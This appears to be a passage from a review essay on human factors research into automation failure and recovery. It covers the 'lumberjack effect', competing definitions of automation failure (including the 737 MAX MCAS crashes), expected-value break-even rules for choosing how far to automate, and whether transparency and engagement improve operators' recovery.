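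Endsley found similar nonsignificant trends in two of the others. In one, which had only three people in each condition, military personnel did worse with a highly automated system (p = .07). In the other, 20 experienced air traffic controllers tended to do better by hand than with an unreliable aid for detecting conflicts between aircraft (p = .14). Jamieson and Skraaning objected to treating such trends as findings. They are right about each one, but Endsley took both studies from those they had cited against the lumberjack effect, rather than picking convenient ones. The controller study compared an aid with no aid, so even a significant result would not show that a higher degree of automation does more harm.

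The fourth study, an experiment on pilots using icing displays, is a much bigger problem for Jamieson and Skraaning. In their slides, they list it as a test of commercial pilots in a full-scope simulator with complex scenarios, and they record only a benefit in routine performance. But wrong information harmed these pilots most when they used the more automated display, so their experience and the realistic setting did not prevent this.

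Endsley also cited real accidents, classifying 58 percent of the 26 aircraft accidents and incidents in Gawron's review as cases in which pilots were out of the loop or had lost situation awareness. This is good evidence that professionals can lose track of automated systems, but it cannot show that they do so more often as automation increases. A list of accidents omits the flights on which automation prevented one, and it contains no data on how the same crews would have performed with less automation.

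Her better point was that the lumberjack effect is a matter of probability. On her view, more automation makes trouble after a failure more likely, so a few studies without the effect do not refute it. Jamieson and Skraaning treat it as a universal prediction that a designer could apply to any system. The two positions are partly compatible, because a tendency averaged over many settings can be real and still predict poorly what happens in one particular control room.

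### What might protect a trained crew

Several features of nuclear work could weaken the lumberjack effect, but no experiment has tested this by varying them together with the degree of automation and then making the automation fail.

One possible explanation is that the operators worked in crews. In a crew of three, one operator may notice what another has stopped checking. But people who share a responsibility sometimes each assume that someone else is handling it, and a crew that looks at a single procedure display may share its mistake. An experimenter could test this explanation by giving the same failing system to individuals and to crews. The French experiment found no loss of recovery among people working alone, which suggests that crews are not essential, but it had only six participants, so this is very weak evidence.

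Procedures may matter more. The relief valve test required operators to confirm that each valve had closed, whether they or the computer carried out the steps. Such a check can replace some of the vigilance that automation erodes, but only for faults that the procedure writers foresaw. Jamieson and Skraaning wondered whether training that relies so heavily on procedures prepares crews for failures that they have to work out for themselves.

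The speed of the process may also matter. A simulated robot arm can hit a table within seconds of a wrong command, whereas many faults in a large plant develop over minutes or hours, which gives operators time to regain their understanding of what is happening. Slowness would then make a loss of situation awareness less harmful without preventing it. The Halden scenarios do not isolate the effect of speed because not all of them were slow. For example, a stuck valve could cool the plant rapidly. Endsley argued that the kind of task matters too, and that people are more likely to fall out of the loop when automation takes over continuous control, such as steering, than when it helps them work through a checklist.

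Licensed operators know their plant far better than a student who has had a day of practice, and they rehearse emergencies they rarely face. That preparation may let them cope when they lose an aid. But the Halden operators had learned their jobs without the automated procedures. Operators who had used those procedures for ten years might, as Bainbridge predicted, have lost some of the skill that made the 2002 operators resilient.

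A direct test would use a procedure system that gives each crew one wrong instruction, without warning, after a long period of correct ones. Each degree of automation would need different crews, because a crew can be surprised only once. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a large effect (0.8 standard deviations) between only two degrees of automation, researchers would need about 52 crews. With three operators per crew, that is 156 licensed operators, more than six times as many as took part at Halden.

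## What counts as an automation failure

Researchers must define an automation failure before they can test how well people recover from one. Wickens and colleagues partly dismissed the Halden result because a valve had failed, not the procedure system. They used a narrow definition, under which automation fails only when the aid itself breaks down or gives wrong output. But in a 2017 paper with Angelia Sebok, Wickens had used a broad definition, which counts any automation behaviour the operator does not expect. A procedure system that stalls halfway through a test would probably meet the broad definition, and the crews' steady performance would then count as evidence against the lumberjack effect.

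### Accidents in which the automation worked

The narrow definition excludes some of the best-known automation accidents. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners, flown by Lion Air and Ethiopian Airlines, crashed after a program called MCAS repeatedly pushed their noses down. Boeing had added MCAS to correct the aircraft's behaviour near a stall, when the wings are about to lose lift. Van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024) explain in *Framing Automation and Human Error* that the original program acted when a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle, the autopilot was off, and the wing flaps were fully retracted. MCAS then lowered the nose for 8.5 seconds, and repeated this for as long as the conditions lasted.

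On both flights the sensor was wrong and MCAS did what its designers had programmed it to do. On the narrow definition, only the sensor failed. The same reasoning applies to a Turkish Airlines flight that crashed near Amsterdam in 2009. False sensor data caused the automatic throttle to switch to the mode for the last moments before touchdown and cut the power, while the autopilot held the descent path until the aircraft stalled.

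Van Paassen and colleagues reject this distinction. Operators care about what the automation does for them, so they regard any loss of support as a failure, even if an engineer might say that a faulty sensor is not part of the automation. For cars, the engineering society SAE counts only malfunctions as failures of driving automation. By that definition, a system that loses the lane markings in bad weather has reached a design limit but has not failed, although the driver has to take over in either case.

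The narrow definition could leave out many of the 26 aircraft accidents and incidents in Gawron's review, as Endsley classifies them. In 61 percent, complex automation did not behave as the crew expected or as the situation required. In 38 percent, someone selected the wrong mode or disconnected the system by accident. Wrong inputs contributed to 8 percent, or two events. These groups can overlap, and none consists of aids that simply broke. It is therefore inconsistent to cite such accidents as evidence for the lumberjack effect while dismissing the Halden study because only a valve failed. Endsley does not dismiss the study on that ground.

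### Why the broad definition is hard to test

The broad definition covers all these accidents, but it also makes failure depend on what the operator knows. If an autopilot levels off earlier than a student pilot expects, it has failed by this definition, even if an experienced pilot in the next seat sees nothing unusual. Caldwell, who studies spaceflight operations, pointed out that people learn a system by correcting their mistaken ideas about it. The broad definition would count much of this ordinary learning as automation failure.

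Counting surprises as failures also makes the lumberjack effect hard to refute. If crews in a simulator recover equally well at every degree of automation, a defender of the effect can say that they must have expected the event, so there was no failure to recover from. If the crews do badly, the defender can take their confusion as evidence that the event was unexpected and count the result in favour of the effect. Complex automation also surprises people more often, so researchers who use this definition may find more failures at higher degrees of automation without measuring recovery.

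Researchers can avoid this circularity by defining the failure before they see how people respond, using only what went wrong in the system. Jamieson and Skraaning proposed such a classification in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), sorting failures by mechanism, meaning a recognisable pattern in how a system goes wrong. They argued that both definitions limit what models of human performance can explain, and they wanted to help experimenters build more realistic failures.

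| Class | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary failure | A single automatic function stops working or malfunctions | An autopilot loses electrical power |
| Systemic failure | Sensors, equipment and automatic functions combine to produce the wrong behaviour | MCAS acts on a false sensor reading |
| Breakdown in human-automation interaction | The design does not suit the people who use it | An autopilot changes mode by itself and the pilots do not realise |
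| Human or organisational slip or misconception | People misuse or misunderstand the automation, often because of poor training or policies | The crew of Eastern Air Lines Flight 401 accidentally switched off an automatic function |

Jamieson and Skraaning described the first three classes as challenges that automation causes, and put slips in a separate group. Under this middle position, the 737 MAX crashes are automation failures, but not every misunderstanding is.

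The classes overlap more than the table suggests. In a later reply to critics, Jamieson and Skraaning put the Turkish Airlines crash in two of them. The throttle was working outside the conditions it was designed for, which makes the failure systemic, and it had entered a mode the pilots did not expect, which makes it a breakdown in interaction. Loft asked how a hidden flaw in a program's logic differs from a hidden mode. Jamieson and Skraaning answered that designers usually create hidden modes on purpose, however unwisely, but do not intend logical flaws. This distinction may help an engineer, but a pilot trying to work out why the aircraft is descending cannot tell what the designers intended.

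### What the commentators objected to

The *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* invited responses and published fifteen commentaries. Many accepted the project and added to it. Four pointed out that the list lacked failures of foresight, in which designers did not imagine a situation that later occurred. Van Paassen and colleagues give the example of the 737 MAX that lost a cabin wall panel in flight. Its designers had made the cockpit door open automatically if cabin pressure dropped. The door opened as designed, but it slammed into a lavatory door and blocked it. Jamieson and Skraaning agreed that this kind of failure should have been on their list from the start.

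Van Paassen and colleagues proposed four classes of their own. A basic failure occurs when hardware breaks. A design-induced failure occurs when the automation works as built but defeats its user's purpose. Poor coordination leaves people unable to see or predict what the automation is doing. A systemic failure occurs when several automatic functions interfere with one another. These classes largely overlap with the original ones, but they were meant for designers inspecting their own systems rather than for people planning experiments.

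A third group wanted to consider the whole organisation around the machine. Cooke, in *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, doubted that slips belong in a separate category, because the design often encourages them. She suggested that a driver may misunderstand Tesla's driver-assistance system partly because it is called "Autopilot". Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, worried about blame. After an accident, investigators examine the technology if they hear "automation failure", and operators and their training if they hear "human performance challenges". Neither phrase directs attention to a company or regulator that knew about the problem. Chiou also doubted that the field needs a single definition, and suggested overlapping labels, so that poor training could be both an organisational slip and a breakdown in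 interaction.

The sharpest disagreement was about whether the cause of a failure matters to the person dealing with it. Pritchett, who studies safety in air transport, argued that it often does not, because pilots first have to stabilize the aircraft, often by switching the automation off, and can leave the diagnosis to maintenance staff. Endsley noted that nobody had shown that people respond differently to the thirteen kinds of failure she counted in the list, and Jamieson and Skraaning conceded this. Mumaw, in *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024), argued that the main job of human factors specialists is to specify how a display shows what the automation is doing, whether it has failed or is performing as designed.

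Some evidence suggests that the kind of failure can matter. Cooke describes a 2021 experiment by Demir and colleagues in which teams of three took reconnaissance photographs with a simulated remotely piloted aircraft. One team member worked for the experimenters and played an artificial teammate that sometimes misunderstood messages. At other times, part of the display that showed locations failed. The two real participants passed each other the missing information when the display failed, but when the artificial teammate failed, only repeating the request worked, and many teams gave up and missed the photograph. Some participants assumed the mistake was their own because they thought the machine should know the task better than they did.

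The two failures called for different remedies, so some of the difference was inevitable. Participants also expected more of a teammate than of a display, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of that expectation from the effect of the failure's mechanism. Still, if such differences are common, the size of the lumberjack effect could depend on which failure an experimenter chooses.

Jamieson and Skraaning published a revised taxonomy with their reply. They widened loss of power to include hydraulic and pneumatic power, and accepted van Paassen and colleagues' distinction between older aircraft with many separate automatic functions and newer ones that integrate them. They also reworded some entries to make it harder to blame operators. But they kept human and organisational slips in a separate group. They argued that if every bad outcome involving people and automation counted as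 an automation failure, experimenters could no longer use the term to decide what to test. They also found that each added detail made the entries harder to understand, and that details from one industry might not apply to another.

This seems a reasonable trade-off for their purpose, because an experimenter needs failures that can be produced in a simulator, whereas an accident investigator needs to know the organisational causes. The taxonomy gives experimenters a list of failures to choose from, but it does not predict which of them people will handle badly.

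### How few kinds of failure experiments use

Jamieson and Skraaning thought that experimenters relied almost entirely on one kind of failure, the sudden and unexplained loss of an automatic function. Kanaan and Donmez tested this claim against research on driving automation. They reviewed 164 studies and sorted 93 failure events into the original classes. Eighty-two were breakdowns in interaction in which the automation entered an unexpected or hidden mode. Twenty-two were takeovers that an elementary failure could have caused, and only two were systemic failures. These counts total more than 93, so some events must have fitted more than one class.

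The count contradicts Jamieson and Skraaning's view that elementary failures dominate, at least for driving, but it supports their broader complaint about lack of variety. Many of the studies used similar scenarios in which a driver had to take over the car. Kanaan and Donmez suggested reasons for this, including convenience, limited resources and uncertainty about how new technology will fail. Some researchers may also have been studying questions that did not require varied failures. None of the fifteen commentaries defended the usual choice of failures as realistic.

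Loft criticised how experiments, including his own, time failures. Researchers typically decide that an aid will be wrong in, say, a fifth of trials, and then scatter the errors at random. In his simulated air traffic control task, the aid misses some aircraft on a collision course, and participants cannot see why it missed those and not others, so they can learn only how often it fails. In aviation and defence, Loft had seen operators learn when their automation was likely to fail, because its reliability depended on conditions they could recognise.

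Knowing when an aid is likely to fail can help a user catch many more of its errors. Suppose an aid is wrong in 20 percent of cases, and the user has time to check only 20 percent of its answers. If the errors are random, the user will catch about a fifth of them. Now suppose one case in five occurs in fog, where the aid is wrong 90 percent of the time, while in clear weather it is wrong only 2.5 percent of the time. The overall error rate is still 20 percent, but a user who checks only the fog cases will catch 90 percent of the errors.

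Experiments with random errors may therefore exaggerate the harm that failures do to experienced operators. They may also understate it, because real automation often fails in conditions, such as fog, that make the person's own task harder. These experiments can't show whether a higher degree of automation makes it harder to learn when an aid is likely to fail. This is plausible because someone who receives only the final answer may see less of the conditions that produced it. *Human Automation Coordination* (Hopkins, 2019) moved towards more realistic failures with a driving-simulator experiment that distinguished predictable failures, where something outside the car hinted that the automation might fail, from unpredictable ones.

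### Which failures the lumberjack evidence covers

Most of the evidence for the lumberjack effect comes from aids that stop working, which is an elementary failure, or from aids that keep running but give wrong output, as in the icing, taxi and Berlin experiments. Wrong output is harder to classify because the experimenters specified what participants would see but not always what had gone wrong inside the aid. The same wrong diagnosis could come from bad sensor data or a programming error.

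In those three experiments, participants still had some reliable evidence to check the aid against, such as the feel of the aircraft, the map or the tank readings. In the robot-arm experiment that Wickens described to NASA, the hazard warning failed along with the guidance, but the camera views were still accurate.

The sensor that misled MCAS on the 737 MAX also fed other systems, which left the pilots in a worse position. Van Paassen and colleagues report that the faulty sensor lowered the captain's altitude reading by more than 200 feet and the speed reading by 13 knots. It also triggered warnings about low speed and the feel of the controls, and made the captain's control column shake. Boeing had expected pilots to recognise the fault and follow an existing checklist, but they were already diagnosing several other problems when MCAS began to act.

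Experiments on the lumberjack effect have hardly tested systemic failures like this, which damage the evidence people would use to detect them. The Halden valve fault was systemic in Jamieson and Skraaning's terms, but it did not corrupt the crews' other information. A higher degree of automation might make recovery from a failure that does much worse, since the operator has less independent knowledge to fall back on. Or the failure might be so confusing that people do badly at every degree of automation.

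The design of the automation can also change which failures happen. When Boeing revised MCAS, it added a check that the aircraft's two sensors agree to within 5.5 degrees, and limited the program to acting once per episode. This should prevent a single bad sensor from triggering it, but MCAS now depends on five conditions instead of three, so its behaviour is harder for pilots to predict. Van Paassen and colleagues see a similar trade-off in integrated cockpits, which cope better with the loss of one sensor but are harder to understand. Experimenters who impose the same failure at every degree of automation can measure recovery, but not whether one design would have avoided the failure.

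Many driving studies examine breakdowns in interaction, but Kanaan and Donmez's review included many studies that did not compare degrees of automation, so it does not show whether hidden modes cause more trouble as automation increases. Slips are even harder to test because the participant has to make the mistake. An experimenter can switch an aid off at a chosen moment, but cannot easily get a pilot to disconnect it by accident and not notice.

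Jamieson and Skraaning have begun simulator experiments at Halden on how nuclear operators respond to systemic failures. They plan to first find out whether such failures cause operators trouble and, if so, look for remedies. They would need to repeat the same systemic failure at several degrees of automation to test the lumberjack effect as well.

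## Calculating when routine gains outweigh failure losses

A designer choosing an aid needs to know how often it fails and how much it helps the rest of the time, as well as how well people recover from its failures. A severe loss that happens once in a million uses may matter less than a small gain on all the others. The usual way to weigh these gains and losses is to calculate the expected value, the average result over many uses.

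### The break-even rule

Suppose an aid fails with probability p each time someone uses it. When it works, the user gains an amount G compared with doing the task by hand. When it fails, the user loses an amount L compared with doing the task by hand. G and L must be in the same unit, such as minutes or dollars. The expected gain per use is then

(1 – p)G – pL

The average gain over manual work is zero when p = G/(G + L), the break-even point. An aid that fails less often than that does better than manual work on average. When L is much larger than G, the break-even point is close to G/L, so if a failure loses a thousand times what a routine use gains, the aid breaks even at about one failure in a thousand uses.

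L counts only the extra loss from automation. If a patient's symptoms are so unusual that a doctor working alone would also have missed the disease, an aid that misses it adds no harm. Accident reports therefore give a poor estimate of L, because they rarely show what would have happened without the aid.

Suppose aid A saves two minutes on a case when it works and adds 198 minutes when it fails. It breaks even at a failure rate of 2/(2 + 198), or 1 percent. Aid B, which does more of the work, saves three minutes when it works but adds 597 minutes when it fails, so it breaks even at a failure rate of 3/(3 + 597), or 0.5 percent. The table shows the average number of minutes each aid saves per case if both fail equally often.

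| Failure probability | Aid A | Aid B | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.80 | 2.40 | B |
| 0.25% | 1.50 | 1.50 | A or B |
| 0.4% | 1.20 | 0.60 | A |
| 0.5% | 1.00 | 0.00 | A |
| 1% | 0.00 | –3.00 | A or manual work |
| 2% | –2.00 | –9.00 | Manual work |

At 0.4 percent, B still beats manual work but saves only half as much time as A, so each aid should be compared with the next best option. B saves one more minute than A when it works and loses 399 more when it fails, so it is the better choice only if p is below 1/(1 + 399), or 0.25 percent.

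A designer rarely knows p exactly, and underestimating it can waste much more time than overestimating it. Wrongly choosing A wastes at most one minute per case, even if the aid never fails. Wrongly choosing B wastes three minutes per case if the failure probability is 1 percent and seven if it is 2 percent. Uncertainty about p is therefore a reason to prefer the less automated aid when losses grow much faster than gains.

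The more automated aid may also fail more often. Wickens and his colleagues give a reason to expect this of aids that recommend actions. A good treatment recommendation depends on the correct diagnosis and on how bad an unnecessary operation is compared with an untreated disease. A physician or patient may weigh those outcomes differently from the software, and so consider some recommendations wrong even when the diagnosis is correct. If A fails in 0.4 percent of cases, B has to fail in fewer than 0.3 percent to be the better choice.

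### How far to automate

The 2014 meta-analysis made a similar argument by drawing routine performance and failure recovery as curves. It argued that if the recovery curve stays flat up to some degree of automation, designers should automate up to that point, because routine performance improves without recovery getting worse.

The break-even rule leads to the same answer, because a further step in automation along the flat stretch adds no loss, so any extra gain justifies it, however often the aid fails. Automating beyond the flat stretch can still be worthwhile if failures are rare or do little harm, which is why Wickens and his colleagues see no objection to a highly automated photocopier.

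In Textor's taxi experiment, wrong advice did more harm only when the aid went from suggesting three pairs to suggesting one. That step raised accuracy by 10 points when the aid was right and lowered it by 11 when the aid was wrong, so the gains and losses would cancel if the aid were wrong on 10/(10 + 11), or about 48 percent, of trials. The aid was wrong on only 20 percent, so the single suggestion gave the best average performance even though it produced the lumberjack effect. With it, about 83 percent of choices were correct overall, against 77 percent with three pairs and 70 percent with the list.

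This calculation treats all wrong choices as equally bad. Showing three pairs would be better if a mistake made when the aid is wrong were more than 3.6 times as bad as one made when it is right. If the aid were wrong on only 1 percent of trials, the mistake would have to be about 90 times as bad. A taxi company would probably choose the single suggestion, but a ratio of 90 is quite possible in a cockpit or an operating theatre.

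### Choosing who should detect a fault

Designers can assign fault detection to a person or a machine. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, proposed an expected-value criterion for this choice. "Failure" here means a fault in the system being monitored, such as an overheating engine, not a failure of the automation. Either the person or the machine can miss a fault or raise a false alarm.

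The criterion requires the probability of each error for the person and for the automation, the costs and benefits of wrong and right decisions, and the prior probability of a fault, meaning how likely one is before anybody looks. Let f be the prior probability, m₁ and m₂ the probabilities that the person and the automation miss a fault, and q₁ and q₂ their probabilities of a false alarm. Let M be how much worse it is to miss a fault than to catch it, and F how much worse a false alarm is than correctly doing nothing. Automation then has the higher expected value when

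f(m₁ – m₂)M > (1 – f)(q₂ – q₁)F

The left side is the benefit of missing fewer faults, and the right side is the loss from raising more false alarms. Suppose a person misses 10 percent of faults and raises a false alarm in 1 percent of normal checks, while the automation misses 2 percent and raises a false alarm in 3 percent. If one check in a thousand involves a real fault, automation is better only when a miss is at least 250 times as bad as a false alarm. If one check in a hundred does, the threshold falls to 25 times, because there are fewer false alarms for each real fault.

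Sheridan and Parasuraman pointed out that designers can use the same method to compare modes of automation, such as one that warns a person and one that acts by itself. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, worked through such a comparison for a car whose computer watches both the road and the driver. If the computer judges that the car ahead is braking hard and the driver is not responding, it sounds a warning or applies the brakes, depending on the mode.

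To prevent an accident, the computer has to be right about both the road and the driver. A warning also requires the driver to respond. If each of the computer's judgments is right 99 percent of the time and drivers respond to 80 percent of warnings, warnings prevent 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.8, or about 78 percent, of the accidents that inattentive drivers would otherwise have, while automatic braking prevents about 98 percent.

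The computer wrongly detects danger equally often in both designs. A needless warning irritates drivers and may lead them to distrust the system, whereas needless braking could cause a rear-end collision. Inagaki and Sheridan note that the computer could make fewer such mistakes by waiting for more information. Drivers would then have less time to react to a warning.

These formulas describe what happens after a driver fails to respond, but not how often that happens. The lumberjack effect suggests that drivers might pay less attention if they knew the car would brake for them. Suppose that drivers with a warning system are inattentive in 5 percent of dangerous situations, and that attentive drivers always brake in time. With the figures above, about 1.1 percent of dangerous situations would end in an accident with the warning system. Automatic braking would lead to more accidents only if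 drivers became inattentive in more than 54 percent of dangerous situations. That margin is wide, but the calculation ignores the harm from needless braking.

### When a person checks the alerts

In many workplaces an aid raises an alert and a person decides whether to believe it. *Systems with Human Monitors* models this arrangement as two detectors watching noisy signals that are partly correlated, so what misleads one tends to mislead the other. Designers usually set an aid's alert threshold to give the best detection and false-alarm rates for the aid alone. In the model, that threshold is not the best one for the person and the aid together, because their joint performance depends heavily on how the person responds to alerts.

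In a thousand checks, the automated detector in the earlier example would raise about one correct alert and 30 false ones. An operator who investigates all of them spends time on false alarms but benefits from the detector's low miss rate. An operator who learns that 97 percent of alerts are false may start ignoring them, and then the low miss rate helps little. A less sensitive setting might suit the second operator better, although the detector would perform worse on its own.

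People also tend to gain less from an imperfect aid than they could. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, McCarley notes that users often disregard such an aid even when its advice would help, and compares aided performance with mathematical models of how well people could combine the information. Under the standard assumptions of signal detection theory, with two equally likely answers, two independent detectors that are each right 77 percent of the time could together be right 85 percent. If their noise had a correlation of 0.5, they could reach only 80 percent. A person who ignored the aid would stay at 77 percent. A designer who calculates G by assuming that people combine the information as well as possible will therefore overestimate it.

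A simpler approach is to look for the reliability below which an aid is worse than no aid. Wickens told his NASA audience that this threshold is 75 percent. He noted that aids that warn air traffic controllers of conflicts between aircraft are only 70 to 80 percent reliable but still help controllers.

By the break-even rule, a 75 percent reliability threshold is right only if a failure loses three times as much as a success gains. Aids A and B have to be 99 and 99.5 percent reliable to break even, so a designer who applied the 75 percent threshold to them could accept aids that lose far more than they gain. The threshold may be a fair guide to how accurately people detect things with an aid, but it doesn't account for the losses their errors cause.

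Reliability can also be misleading when faults are rare. If one check in a thousand involves a fault, a detector that never raises an alert is right 99.9 percent of the time but misses every fault. Sheridan and Parasuraman's criterion avoids this problem by using separate miss and false-alarm rates.

### Software that predicts the loss

To use the break-even rule before building a system, a designer has to predict how badly operators will cope when the system fails. Wickens and his colleagues developed three software tools to make this prediction, with NASA funding.

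All three tools include a model of how people notice unexpected changes on a display. It builds on an earlier model of where people look, which Wickens summarised in his slides. People look more at a display if it is conspicuous, they expect something to happen there and the information is valuable to their task. They look less if moving their eyes there takes effort. The tools represent a rare automation failure as an event with low expectancy, which slows detection. A flashing message speeds detection, and a heavy workload or a display far from where the person is looking slows it.

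| What the tool covers | What the user enters | What it predicts | How it compared with evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight management computers in cockpits | Layout of displays and controls, terms, symbols, modes and procedures | Which parts of the design are likely to cause pilots trouble | Five raters used it on three designs, and the ranking matched expectations |
| A robot arm like the one on the International Space Station | Among other things, how much of the steering is automated | How much less operators watch for errors, and how they handle a failure | Correlation of 0.97 with results from 36 people in three conditions |
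| A life-support system that astronauts monitor while steering a robot arm | Degree of automation, reliability, how conspicuous the failure is, and whether advice is wrong or missing | Time to detect and repair a fault | Correlations of 0.99 for detection and 0.88 for repair, in four conditions |

The robot-arm tool's model predicts that failure recovery gets worse because operators look less often at the display that would reveal a wrong path. As the autopilot takes over, the arm moves more smoothly, so there is less to see on that display, and operators also expect fewer errors. As a result, they notice a wrong path later or not at all.

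The correlations are high, but each compares only three or four averages. With three points, chance alone would produce a correlation at least as strong as 0.97, in either direction, about 16 percent of the time. With four points, chance would produce a correlation at least as strong as the one reported 12 percent of the time for repair times and 1 percent of the time for detection times. Of these results, only the one for detection is hard to attribute to chance. A high correlation also does not mean that the predicted times are accurate, because predictions exactly twice as long as the real times would still correlate perfectly with them.

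The test of the cockpit tool is weaker. Raters gave the lowest score to a commercial system with known problems, a middle score to a newer one that corrected some of those problems, and the highest score to one that human factors specialists had designed to avoid such problems. But the scores don't show whether pilots make fewer mistakes with a higher-rated system.

The life-support tool comes closest to what the break-even rule needs, since a designer can convert detection and repair times into a loss. However, the user can only label a failure as expected or unexpected, so the tool treats a surprise that comes once a month the same as one that comes once in ten years. In the experiment that tested the tool, the unexpected failure was an aid that suddenly gave no advice, so the good match does not show how well the tool predicts responses to wrong advice.

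### The price of checking

People can also reduce losses by checking what an aid produces, but checking takes time. Recent models of generative AI include that time. *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) models a firm whose junior workers solve easy problems and pass hard ones to experts. AI takes over the easiest problems and gets a fraction h of them wrong. People without the relevant knowledge can't tell its errors from correct answers, so workers check every answer and redo the wrong ones.

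Let the time to do a task by hand be 1, the time to check an AI answer t_v and the time to redo a wrong one t_r. Each task then takes an average of t_v + h × t_r with AI, and AI saves labour if this is less than 1, or

h < (1 – t_v)/t_r

In one of their numerical examples, checking the AI's work takes half as long as doing the task, and redoing a failed task takes 0.8 times as long. AI saves labour in this example if it gets fewer than 62.5 percent of tasks wrong. The condition is stricter when the AI handles problems too hard for the firm's current workers, because the firm then has to pay for workers who know enough to check it.

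An error rate of 62.5 percent seems absurdly high because the model assumes that workers catch every error, so wrong answers only waste time. The model therefore estimates the loss when checking is perfect, while the simple break-even rule estimates the loss from errors that nobody catches. Real checking falls in between, since people miss some errors even when told to check, as many of the Berlin students did.

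Combining the two approaches shows how much it matters that workers catch errors. Suppose an AI system is wrong 1 percent of the time and each uncaught error causes a loss equal to the time needed to do 100 tasks by hand. With the same checking and redoing times, workers who catch 90 percent of errors save an average of about 39 percent of the time a task takes by hand, while those who catch only half save nothing.

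The same calculation shows why people stop checking. Suppose each check takes half as long as the task and always catches the error, and each uncaught error loses as much time as 100 tasks take. Checking every task then saves time only if the error rate is above about 0.5 percent. Someone who stops checking a very reliable system may therefore be making a reasonable choice on average, provided that they are right about the error rate and the time lost to each error.

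Xu and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Bastani and Cachon that motivating people to stay vigilant can become more expensive as AI errors become rarer. For example, a firm might pay workers a bonus only when they catch an error. If one answer in ten is wrong, a worker has to check ten answers on average to earn the bonus, which takes as long as doing five tasks. If one in a thousand is wrong, it takes as long as doing 500 tasks, so the bonus has to be a hundred times larger to make the effort worthwhile.

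### Where the calculation breaks down

All these calculations need a value for p, which may be unknown for a very reliable aid. If an aid works in all 200 uses of a trial, its true failure probability could still be as high as 1.5 percent at the 95 percent confidence level, and at that rate aids A and B are both worse than manual work. A company would need about 1,200 uses without a failure to show that p is below 0.25 percent, the point at which B overtakes A. Even then, the estimate applies only to the conditions of the trial and may be wrong after a software update or when users start giving the aid harder cases.

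The rule also treats p and L as independent, but L may grow as p shrinks, because people who have rarely or never seen an aid fail may check it less and be less prepared when it does. Suppose engineers halve aid A's failure probability from 0.4 to 0.2 percent, but the loss at a failure rises from 198 to 398 minutes because users have become less watchful. The average saving stays at exactly 1.20 minutes per case. L cannot keep growing indefinitely if there is a limit to how much harm a failure can do. Once people have stopped checking altogether, reduced checking can no longer raise L, and greater reliability increases the average saving.

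When losses have no obvious limit, even a large record of failures can be misleading. Suppose 99 percent of failures lose 1,000 minutes each and the other 1 percent lose a million minutes each. The average loss is 10,990 minutes. A company that has seen 50 failures has about a 60 percent chance of never having seen the worst kind, in which case it would estimate L at 1,000. If its aid saves two minutes a case and fails once in a thousand uses, the company would think it was gaining about a minute per case when it was losing nine.

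An average is also a poor guide for an organisation that would not survive its first bad failure. Sheridan and Parasuraman discussed decision criteria other than expected value. A designer could instead choose the option with the smallest worst-case loss, but this rule would reject A and B however rarely they failed, along with most other automation. A more practical approach is to set a limit on the loss, then choose the design with the highest expected gain within that limit. With a limit of 300 minutes, the designer would choose A whenever p was below 1 percent and would never choose B. The limit cannot be calculated, because it is a judgment about what loss is tolerable.

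The automation's failures and the person's may also not be independent. Suppose automation misses 1 percent of faults and the person backing it up misses 10 percent. If the misses are independent, one fault in a thousand gets past both. But the faults that the automation misses may be hard for the person too. If the person misses half of those, five in a thousand get through. Inagaki and Sheridan explicitly assume that the computer's errors about the road and about the driver are independent. The assumption is cautious in their case because the system needs both judgments to be right. If the errors always happened together, automatic braking would prevent 99 percent of the accidents instead of 98.

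It also matters whether failures occur independently or together. Suppose an office handles 1,000 cases a day with aid A, which fails in 0.4 percent of them. If the failures are independent, about four cases a day go wrong and staff spend some 800 minutes fixing them, well below the roughly 2,000 minutes the aid saves on the other cases. If the aid instead works perfectly on 249 days and gets every case wrong on the 250th, perhaps because of a faulty update, the average saving is still 1,200 minutes a day, but staff would need 3,300 extra hours to fix the errors from the bad day. They would probably not finish in time, and the delayed cases would cause further losses. The true L would therefore be larger than the 198 minutes the company had measured when failures came one at a time.

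## Whether transparency and engagement improve recovery

A designer can limit the loss from failures by choosing a less automated aid, but then gives up some of the routine gain. Wickens thinks better displays might avoid this sacrifice. If people recover badly because they have lost track of the automation, showing them what it is doing should improve their recovery without making the automation less useful. He calls this a possible "free lunch". Researchers use the term transparency for design that shows what the automation is doing, why, and how certain its output is.

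Other remedies are meant to keep people engaged in the task. A designer can leave the choice of action to the person, ask for the person's answer before showing the automation's, or let people see the automation fail during training.

These remedies work only if people use what they provide. Some of the Berlin students opened every reading they needed to reject a wrong diagnosis but accepted it anyway, so more information on the screen might not have helped them.

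### A side view for air traffic controllers

Wickens blames people's poor understanding of highly automated systems partly on the generation effect and partly on displays that do not show what the automation is doing. Better displays could be enough if poor displays are the main cause. If the generation effect matters most, the remedy is to give people back some of the choices, which makes the automation less useful.

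His evidence that displays matter comes from Fitri Trapsilawati's doctoral research in Singapore. She tested 48 people with air traffic control experience, who used an aid that recommended manoeuvres when two aircraft were on course to come too close. The radar screen showed the aircraft from above, which made their relative altitudes hard to judge. Half the participants also had a side view that showed altitudes and the path of the recommended manoeuvre.

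The aid gave perfect advice for several blocks of traffic, then recommended a manoeuvre that would have brought the aircraft into conflict with a third one. Wickens reports that this first failure sharply reduced the share of conflicts that participants resolved, but that the side view removed much of the drop. The side view also helped a little while the advice was right, and participants who had it answered more questions about the traffic correctly.

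Trapsilawati's study is the most direct support for Wickens's claim because it measures the response to a first, unexpected failure. However, it tested failures of only one degree of automation, an aid that recommends actions. Wickens acknowledges that the full experiment, which would also test the failure of an aid that only assesses the situation, "remains to be done". The result suggests that a display can reduce the loss from a failure, but not that it weakens the link between the degree of automation and the loss.

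The side view also shows the traffic more than it explains the aid, so it might help even a controller who had no aid. It counts as transparency because Wickens's definition includes a clear picture of the raw data the automation is processing. People caught a bad recommendation more often when they could see the aircraft it would cause a collision with. This finding provides little evidence about whether explanations help.

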